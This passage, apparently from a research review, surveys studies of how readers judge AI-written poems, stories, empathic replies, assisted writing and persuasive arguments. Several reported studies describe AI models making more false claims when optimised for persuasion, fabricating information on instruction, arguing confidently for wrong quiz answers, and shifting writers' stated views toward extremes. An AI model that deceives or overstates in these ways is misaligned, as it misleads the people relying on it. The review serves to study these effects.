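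Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems did better because they were easier to understand. People explaining their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Many apparently expected AI poetry to be bad, so they took enjoying a poem as a sign that a person wrote it. This is similar to how readers mistake ease of reading for truth, except that an easy poem may really be more enjoyable to someone who reads one or two poems a year.

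In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) objected to both the AI poems and the claim that people can't tell them from human ones. Davis found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the AI poems, with one arguable exception. One Chaucer imitation copied the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. In a Ginsberg imitation, art is a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". Nearly all the AI poems had a regular beat, and most were in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes.

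The imitations are so alike that Davis could write a rule for spotting them. It labels a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time for both the AI poems and the human ones. That figure overstates its accuracy because Davis wrote the rule after seeing those poems, but it also correctly labeled 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as not ChatGPT's. The poems are therefore easy to tell apart for anyone who knows what to look for. The participants did not know, and some seem to have treated rhyme as a human skill, although 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones.

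Davis accepts that people liked the AI poems because they were simple, and says that preferring a cheery, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable". He also points out that most of the chosen poets did not write for a mass audience, so Kipling, Longfellow or Dorothy Parker might have done better than T. S. Eliot. His strongest evidence that this preference is old comes from 1929, when the critic I. A. Richards published students' comments on thirteen unsigned poems. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne.

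The experiment therefore shows that people who seldom read poetry prefer simple poems with an obvious mood to difficult ones. It can't show that they prefer AI poems to equally simple human ones, since Porter and Machery didn't include any. It also provides little evidence of how much the poems affected readers. They rated the AI poems as more "moving", but a reader can rate a poem highly on that measure without being moved.

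### Readers who like AI stories and prefer human authors

In August 2026, newspapers reported that people prefer fiction by AI, based on *Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In the published version, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Sears and Weisberg told them, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. People rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, Il Foglio reports, and believing that the author was human raised ratings by a further 3%.

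Readers thus preferred the AI's stories and also preferred human authors. The first result may partly reflect which stories Sears and Weisberg picked, since there were only six. The second has much more support. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 people gave lower ratings to creative writing when they thought a machine had produced it. They did so for poetry and prose, for different emotional tones, and for stories about people, animals and aliens. Part of the pleasure of reading may be learning how another person sees the world, and readers who want that have good reason to care who wrote the story. Il Foglio is therefore too quick to call the preference for human authors an aesthetic prejudice.

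In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers, like Tuzko's Ukrainian readers, gave lower ratings to poems they guessed were by an AI. They gave these poems an average of 1.6 for imagination, compared with 2.5 for poems they thought were by humans. Yet they rated the poems that were actually by an AI similarly to the human poems or higher. Here too, readers may have thought poorly of a poem before they guessed that an AI wrote it. Porter and Machery avoided this problem by assigning labels at random.

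*Bot or not* found that people who knew more about AI were better at telling which stories AI had written, but people who knew more about literature were not. Training in writing does seem to affect which text readers prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had postgraduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When an AI worked from ordinary prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human text. The others chose the AI's text as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

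The trained readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. General readers' tastes varied so much that their overall preference for AI text doesn't reflect a shared standard. Text that few people dislike can do well with such an audience.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies. AI text did well when average readers judged it, even against the work of famous poets, but badly when literary experts compared it with professional work. The paper's analysis of five datasets also found a group of mostly lay readers who valued both rich vocabulary and accessible text. Simplicity is therefore only part of the explanation, since an easy text can still use a wide range of words.

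### A template for sympathy

Messages of comfort lend themselves to conventional emotion, and people rate AI highly at writing them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected members of the public and expert crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from an AI. However, they were rating comfort meant for someone else, so the experiments tested how well a reply expresses compassion, not whether it helps.

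*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines the content of replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three models wrote 303 of the replies, and hired writers with a background in psychology wrote 290. The human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

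Annotators then marked each phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as validating the person's feelings or giving advice. Treating each tactic as a letter, the researchers searched for patterns in the sequences. Most AI replies began with this one:

> X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means that a part is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. X is an expression of the writer's own feeling, P a paraphrase of what the person said, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. Here is an invented reply that fits:

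> I'm so sorry to hear this. You've lost a job you loved, and anyone would be shaken by that. You will get through it. Talking to a friend might help.

The pattern consists of tactics X, P, V, E and A, in that order. It matched 88% to 92% of replies from the three models and 61% of human replies. A longer version, with more rounds of reassurance and advice, matched 83% to 90% of AI replies and made up most of the text in them. This version also matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer models, which the researchers had not used to identify it.

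None of the models' replies included a claim to have been through something similar, which would have been untrue for a model. Among the hired writers, 17% made this claim, and it appeared in 68% of the popular replies that Reddit users had written for each other. "The same thing happened to me" can comfort one reader and seem self-absorbed to another, so leaving it out may be safer for a writer who wants to please everyone.

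Length doesn't explain the ratings. The hired writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two models averaged 147 and 166 words and still scored higher than the hired writers. The template is a more plausible explanation, but comparing existing replies can't show that it caused the difference. Many human replies had the same opening pattern, and the models may have chosen better words within it.

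Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, found that people reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. Personal feedback from an AI coach improved their replies without making them more alike. So people can express empathy well without following one template, and a clumsy reply is poor evidence that its writer doesn't care. Kumar and colleagues also note that recipients feel less heard when they think a reply comes from an AI than when they think a similar one comes from a person. Recipients care about believing that someone took the trouble to write the reply, as well as about how it is worded.

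### How AI help changes the way a writer comes across

Most people who use AI to write put their own name to the result, so readers form an impression of them from words a model chose. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much these impressions differ from the ones the same people give in their own words, a difference they call distortion. Their five studies involved 2,939 British writers, 11,091 readers who rated the writing, and another 8,798 readers in tests of trust and persuasion.

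In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers asked the writer to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and to choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

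Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. They had already written a paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. About half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better.

Separate readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, without knowing that AI might be involved. Röttger and colleagues left out cases where the writer had preferred their own paragraph, since that person would presumably not have used the AI's version. All 29 dimensions changed. These are some of the average differences on scales from 0 to 100:

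| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

AI assistance also made writers seem more educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. It multiplied the odds that readers would place a writer in a higher category of education by 5.3. If half the readers of someone's own paragraph would put her above a certain level of education, about 84% of those who read the AI's version would.

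AI assistance made people sound more hopeful and less angry, which fits the pattern of conventional text. But it also made their opinions seem more extreme, which is possible because a paragraph can sound both friendly and confident.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. It could have made them more accurate, since a model's words may represent a clumsy writer better than her own do.

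The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the tenth percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the ninetieth gained 2.6. A reader comparing the AI versions would find it harder to tell a firm supporter of a policy from a hesitant one.

The three models distorted impressions by nearly the same amount, between 8.6 and 8.8 points on average across the 20 scales. The distortion varied more with what the writer supplied. It averaged 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from and 10.2 when it had bullet points, but 6.0 when it had to "improve" the writer's own paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it. Much of the distortion therefore seems to come from the model filling in what the writer left out, though about half remained even when the writer had already written a whole paragraph.

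### Writers accept changes they object to

Writers rated how they would feel about different kinds of distortion on a scale from 0 to 100. Their acceptance averaged 80.8 for seeming clearer but only 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Yet they usually chose paragraphs that made them seem both clearer and more politically extreme.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the earlier writers had simply not noticed the AI's effects on their text. They studied 669 new writers, some of whom had to dismiss a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing which text they preferred. Depending on the group, the warning covered welcome effects such as clarity, unwelcome ones such as extremity, or both. None of the warnings detectably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

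The experiment doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A writer can know that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme and still not notice that it has done so in the paragraph in front of her. A warning that marked the strengthened sentences would be a better test.

A third study, with 769 writers, tested whether the added extremity could be prevented while the model was writing. All the paragraphs were generated from bullet points, the condition in which the effect had been largest. Without intervention, the effect was 7.4 points. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced it to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

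The other method, reranking, generated several paragraphs and chose among them. Röttger and colleagues had trained two reward models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted how readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (against the proposal) to 100 (for it), and the other predicted, from the bullet points, how they would place the paragraph the writer would have written. For each candidate, the software calculated how much further from the midpoint it was than the writer's own text:

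> δ = |predicted position of candidate − 50| − |predicted position of writer's text − 50|

The software then picked the candidate with the smallest penalty, which was 0.688 per point for a paragraph that was too extreme and 0.448 per point for one that was too moderate. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of error. If the writer's own text would be at 70, a candidate at 74 is 4 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 2.75. A candidate at 64 is 6 points too moderate but gets a penalty of 2.69, so the software would choose it.

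Reranking cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, even though the models' predictions were off by 6 to 9 points on average. But it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%, and removed about a quarter of the gain in apparent confidence and clarity. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so selecting against extremity also selected somewhat against clarity and confidence.

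A company that trains its writing assistant on users' preferences will tend to undo the correction, since users like the corrected paragraphs less. The trade-off between correcting the paragraphs and pleasing users may be avoidable, though. Reranking could only choose among paragraphs the model had already written, and a model trained to state moderate opinions clearly might do better.

### Trust, persuasion and what the writer seemed to know

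Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs, each with one written by a person and one written by AI from that person's bullet points. They chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

In the first test, 802 readers played a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, a reader had 20 pence and could send any part of it to the paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could send some back, so sending more meant trusting the author to be fair. In fact, the authors made no decisions, and the researchers returned one and a half times whatever the reader had sent.

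In the second test, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. The figures for this test compare AI-assisted paragraphs with human ones, so they measure the AI's advantage rather than the full persuasive effect of reading a paragraph.

| Advantage of AI-assisted over human paragraphs | All pairs | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
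| Money sent to the author, out of 20p | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
| Change of opinion towards the paragraph's position, in points out of 100 | +1.41 | None detected | +2.87 |

Almost all of AI text's advantage came from pairs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. When AI text left much the same impression as the person's own words, it was no more persuasive, and readers trusted it only slightly more. This counts against the idea that AI prose has some persuasive quality that readers don't notice. The overall averages could be different for an ordinary mix of paragraphs, because the researchers used only the most and least distorted pairs.

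Informativeness rose more than any other quality, so readers may have changed their minds because the AI paragraphs gave them more reasons to, rather than because of the hopeful tone or the polish. A model given only bullet points has to write out the reasons, and it can add facts and examples that the writer never mentioned. The distortion score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it averages the changes on all 20 scales. A pair could score high because the AI version was much more informative, much more cheerful, or slightly different on every scale.

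The researchers also did not assign distortion at random. AI changed impressions most where the person's own writing was weakest, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain worse human paragraphs. This may explain part of the AI's larger advantage in those pairs.

The trust game also doesn't show that readers believed what the paragraphs said. Someone might send more money to a stranger who seems friendly and educated while doubting her claims about immigration. Readers rated the emotions that writers expressed, but the studies did not measure readers' own emotions, so they can't show whether the cheerful tone affected how readers felt.

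A better test would start from the paragraphs that the model had only rewritten, where it had less room to add reasons. Researchers could remove any new claims, write a hopeful and an angry version of each, and see which earned more money or changed more minds.

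## What makes AI arguments persuasive: style or the number of claims

AI-written paragraphs may have changed readers' minds through their style (polish, tone and confident wording) or through the extra claims they made. Chatbots have an advantage in both, because they write clean prose and can produce more facts in a second than a person can type in several minutes.

Two invented messages in favour of a night bus show the difference:

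> When a city's buses stop at eleven, some of the people who keep the city running have no bus home. A night bus would help everyone get home.

> The trial cost £400,000 and carried 9,000 people a month. A third of them were hospital staff. A taxi home costs them £18.

The message about a promise is better written, but it makes no fact-checkable claims. The message about the trial makes four, so it has a higher claim density.

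If AI arguments persuade mainly through style, an AI that leaves out facts should persuade about as well as one that includes them, and an AI limited to short replies should keep most of its advantage over people. If the number of claims matters most, both changes should make AI less persuasive, and people who make more claims should persuade better than those who make fewer.

### Eight instructions for persuading people

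In their 2025 experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models one of eight instructions at random. These included supplying plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, tying the issue to the person's own values (moral reframing), and drawing out their views before arguing (deep canvassing). A basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The same models wrote under every instruction, so their prose was probably about equally polished throughout.

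Instructing the model to supply information worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results agreed closely with the model's, with correlations of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for the accuracy ratings.

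Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also tended to produce more persuasive arguments. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (95% interval, 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because it is based on averages for only eight instructions.

The figure of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing instructions, so adding one more fact to a message might not have the same effect. A model that concentrates on evidence may also choose more relevant arguments or answer objections more directly. In the same experiments, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more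 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as better-chosen claims.

The advantage of conversation over a single message is similarly hard to interpret. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, a difference of 3.60 points. A conversation of seven turns has room for many more claims than 200 words, but it also lets the AI respond to what the person says, which a fixed message can't do.

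### More claims, more of them false

The most persuasive settings were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

GPT-4o was less accurate under the information instruction but still made more true claims, because it made more claims overall. It made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. At 25 claims, 62% accuracy means about 15 or 16 true claims and 9 or 10 false ones. At 10 claims, 78% accuracy means about 8 true and 2 false. A person who talked to the more persuasive version therefore received roughly twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones.

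Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason AI arguments persuade. To test whether a model persuades better when it can invent whatever suits its case, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of more extensive fabrication. The researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found no sign that false claims added persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims.

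### AI against champion debaters

If AI persuades by making more claims than people can, it should lose its advantage when it can't make as many. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this as part of four experiments, three of them about British policy, with 18,978 conversations in total. People rated their agreement with a proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

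The strongest group of human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and randomly recruited people by 8.2.

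Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could ask what the AI would have written at any point. The estimated gain in persuasiveness from coaching was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −0.5 to 2.5).

For the second intervention, the researchers slowed the AI down. The constrained AI wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to send them:

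| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Unconstrained AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching. The AI's lead over uncoached debaters is 6.0 points here, rather than 4.6, because this comparison uses only AI conversations from the same experiment.

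The constrained AI and the coached debaters tied. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

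### What the tie says about polish

The constrained AI still wrote clean, orderly sentences but lost its lead over the debaters, so polish alone can't have produced that lead. If readers had been responding mainly to well-made prose, the AI's 55 words should still have beaten the 59 words a person typed under time pressure.

But champion debaters can also write clearly, so we can learn little from this comparison about how polish affects readers who would otherwise get clumsy text. The constrained AI had a persuasive effect of about 9.7 points, roughly twice the 4.7 points for randomly recruited people, although the two took part in different experiments. Better prose might explain some of that difference, but so might better arguments or a larger number of claims.

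The constraint also changed several things at once. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the constrained one about 350, estimated by multiplying words per message by the number of turns. People also had to wait a minute and a half for each of the constrained AI's replies. A long answer that arrives instantly may seem impressive whatever it contains, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may give people less chance to think of objections.

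The constraint lowered people's ratings of the AI's argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human. These ratings partly support the claim explanation, because the largest changes were in how informative the AI seemed, but people also found the conversation less pleasant. When the researchers included both the number of words and the number of claims in one statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. This suggests that claims matter more than length, though nobody varied the two separately.

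The tie is evidence against the idea that only the number of claims matters. The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 5, yet they were equally persuasive. If the AI lost 4.2 points entirely because its claims fell from 37 to 12, it lost about 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved. At that rate, the constrained AI would have been more than 3 points ahead of the coached debaters, but the interval rules out a lead that large. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims or listening more closely.

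### Many claims as a surface cue

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims.

If people mostly take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong argument, the number of claims is a surface cue, much as polish might be, and the contrast between style and information largely disappears. In the elaboration likelihood model, which predates chatbots, the number of points is one of the peripheral cues. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found that this cue mainly swayed people with little stake in the issue.

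People in the debater experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. That gap is less certain than it looks, though, because the figures describe only 13 groups, and sorting claims into true and false adds errors that counting them avoids.

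People who are persuaded by a larger number of claims, even false ones, are not necessarily just counting them. Someone who can't tell a false claim from a true one will give the false one weight even if she thinks about it carefully. If a chatbot tells her that a rent cap halved homelessness in some city, and she has no way to check, it is reasonable for her to treat this as relevant. Her mistake is to trust the source, and she may have evaluated the argument well.

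Testing irrelevant claims would distinguish between these explanations better than testing false ones. A message supporting the night bus could add the year the bus company was founded, the size of its fleet and the colour of its seats. If these facts persuaded people as much as the number of hospital staff who ride the bus, readers would be swayed by the number of claims rather than by their content. None of these experiments included that comparison.

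### Taking the facts out

A more direct way to test style is to keep the AI's prose and remove its evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with conspiracy theories, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory she believed, such as that the Moon landings were faked, and rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to change her mind under one of several sets of instructions. These are the results for four of them:

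| Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade, but as briefly as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

When the AI argued without evidence, it told people that the theory was false and then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. To someone who thought the 11 September attacks were an inside job, for example, it might talk about the victims and the first responders. This version showed about as much rapport as the standard one and used far more stories, but it had only about a third of the effect. Even that may overstate the effect of style, because in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had merely chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

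This is strong evidence against the claim that polish persuades regardless of substance. A capable model wrote all the messages, so the ones without evidence were presumably as grammatical and well ordered as the rest, yet they were much less persuasive. The instruction removed reasoning as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It also included no clumsily written messages that contained evidence, so it doesn't show whether polish makes a good argument more persuasive.

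The informing version supports the same conclusion. With no instruction to persuade, the AI dropped most of its rapport-building, but belief fell about as far as before.

The brief version used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but was no less effective. At the rate of 2.6 points per halving, that cut in claims should weaken the effect by about 1.5 points. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger, so a reduction that large is only just compatible with the data. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

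The second experiment, with GPT-5.2, also supports this. A single message that responded to the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, but the interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the loss could be substantial. The 200-word messages on political issues had about 70% of the effect of conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive. A conspiracy theory may be easier to answer in one message because it involves factual claims that evidence can contradict. No single fact is likely to settle a political question such as whether to cap rents, because the answer depends partly on what a person values.

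The kind of information also matters for getting people to act. Facts about the issue had been the worst way to get petition signatures, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to give people facts about what their own donation to Save the Children would achieve. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

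### Confident wording

Style includes more than polish, and the best evidence is for confidence. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in a live chat for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

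Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for the wrong answer:

| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human persuaders | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong, so the human persuaders misled few people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Claude misled more, though most people still resisted it.

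Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the chats that could explain the difference. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. In a model with five features, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 of the roughly 8 points of Claude's advantage. No other feature made a statistically significant contribution.

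That result is weaker than it sounds. The five features included the number of words, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question while the human persuaders wrote 14. The extra words contributed an estimated 4.8 points, more than three times the estimate for maximizers, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the data are consistent with length having a large effect or none. The researchers also didn't assign wording at random. A persuader might write "definitely" more often when he has a good argument, and the argument might persuade readers rather than the word.

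The debater experiments did not repeat the finding. The AI used fewer maximizers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its advantage. The setting was different, since the AI was told to supply information and discussed policies instead of quiz answers. But if AI can persuade better than people while sounding less certain, confident wording can't be the general reason it persuades. In a follow-up to the quiz, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

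Confidence can also backfire when people discover that it is misplaced. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, but its success rate then fell by about one point per question while theirs stayed level. The decline was about 1.6 points per question when Claude argued for the wrong answer and less than half a point, which could be due to chance, when it argued for the right one. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, she followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Quiz takers seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, which was possible only because they sometimes knew the answer. Employers on the freelance website similarly learned that good proposals no longer meant good work.

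### Sounding persuasive and being persuasive

Style seems to matter more when people judge how persuasive an argument is than when researchers measure whether it changes their minds. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) arranged 192 written debates on healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were thirteen computer science students and three language models, each model in three set-ups. Other people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine combinations of model and set-up ranked above all thirteen students.

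A second ranking used formal rules of debate, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. The AI versions did much worse under these rules, while the students remained competitive. Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between rhetorical fluency and argument strength. Nobody could write more than five sentences per turn, so the AI couldn't persuade readers with very long messages, although it could still fit more into each sentence.

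However, the formal ranking is a doubtful measure of good argument because it records who gives way. A stubborn student with a poor case can beat a model that accepts a fair point. Preference training rewards agreeable answers, so it might make a model lose in this way. The human side also consisted of only thirteen students from one university, and the readers did not report whether their own opinions had changed. The readers' choices do show that AI arguments sound good to bystanders, as AI poems and messages of sympathy did to the people who rated them.

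Across studies comparing persuasion by AI and by people, the average difference is close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search ended in May 2025, and five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive current models are.

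Hölbling and colleagues' analysis of 12 comparisons between AI and human persuasion is more useful as evidence about style. Even the older models wrote grammatical, orderly prose, so if that were enough to out-persuade people, they should have done so. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message, usually of under 200 words, which leaves AI little room to make many claims. The other five were conversations, which leave much more room. Hölbling and colleagues could not detect a difference between the two formats until they adjusted for the model and the subject. AI then did relatively better in conversations, which fits the explanation that AI persuades by making more claims, but they warn that 12 results are too few to support an analysis with so many factors.

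The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Some of that variation must come from differences among the human persuaders, because an AI's lead depends heavily on which people it was compared with and how much they could write. A paid persuader typing 14 words per question is easier to beat than a professional who had a week to write a leaflet.

### How long the change lasts

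Most of these effects come from ratings people gave minutes after reading or talking. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in one of the 2025 experiments again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The debater experiments had a longer follow-up. Between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again:

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
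|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, which was still statistically significant. The donation experiment had no detectable effect four and a half months later. When people received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave about as much as the control group.

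Hackenburg and colleagues use these results to test whether the AI had overwhelmed people with claims. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions based on surface cues fade sooner than opinions people have thought through. If the AI had made so many claims that people couldn't think them through, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, and it did not. But the human effect is too uncertain for a close comparison. The interval for the share of the original opinion change that lasted includes both zero and about a quarter, and the AI's share falls between the two.

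Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer than changes in political opinions. Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, the fall in belief had not changed substantially after two months. People keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from every side, which may gradually push their opinions back to where they were, but few regularly hear new arguments that the Moon landing was faked.

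## How far readers' confidence matches the accuracy of AI answers

People in the persuasion experiments seldom noticed when an AI's claims were false, but most of them were discussing questions that have no agreed answer. When a question has a right answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together, researchers can compare how sure readers are of a chatbot's replies with how often those replies are right.

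### Calibration and discrimination

Readers show poor **calibration** when their confidence in AI answers is too high or too low overall, and poor **discrimination** when they are no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

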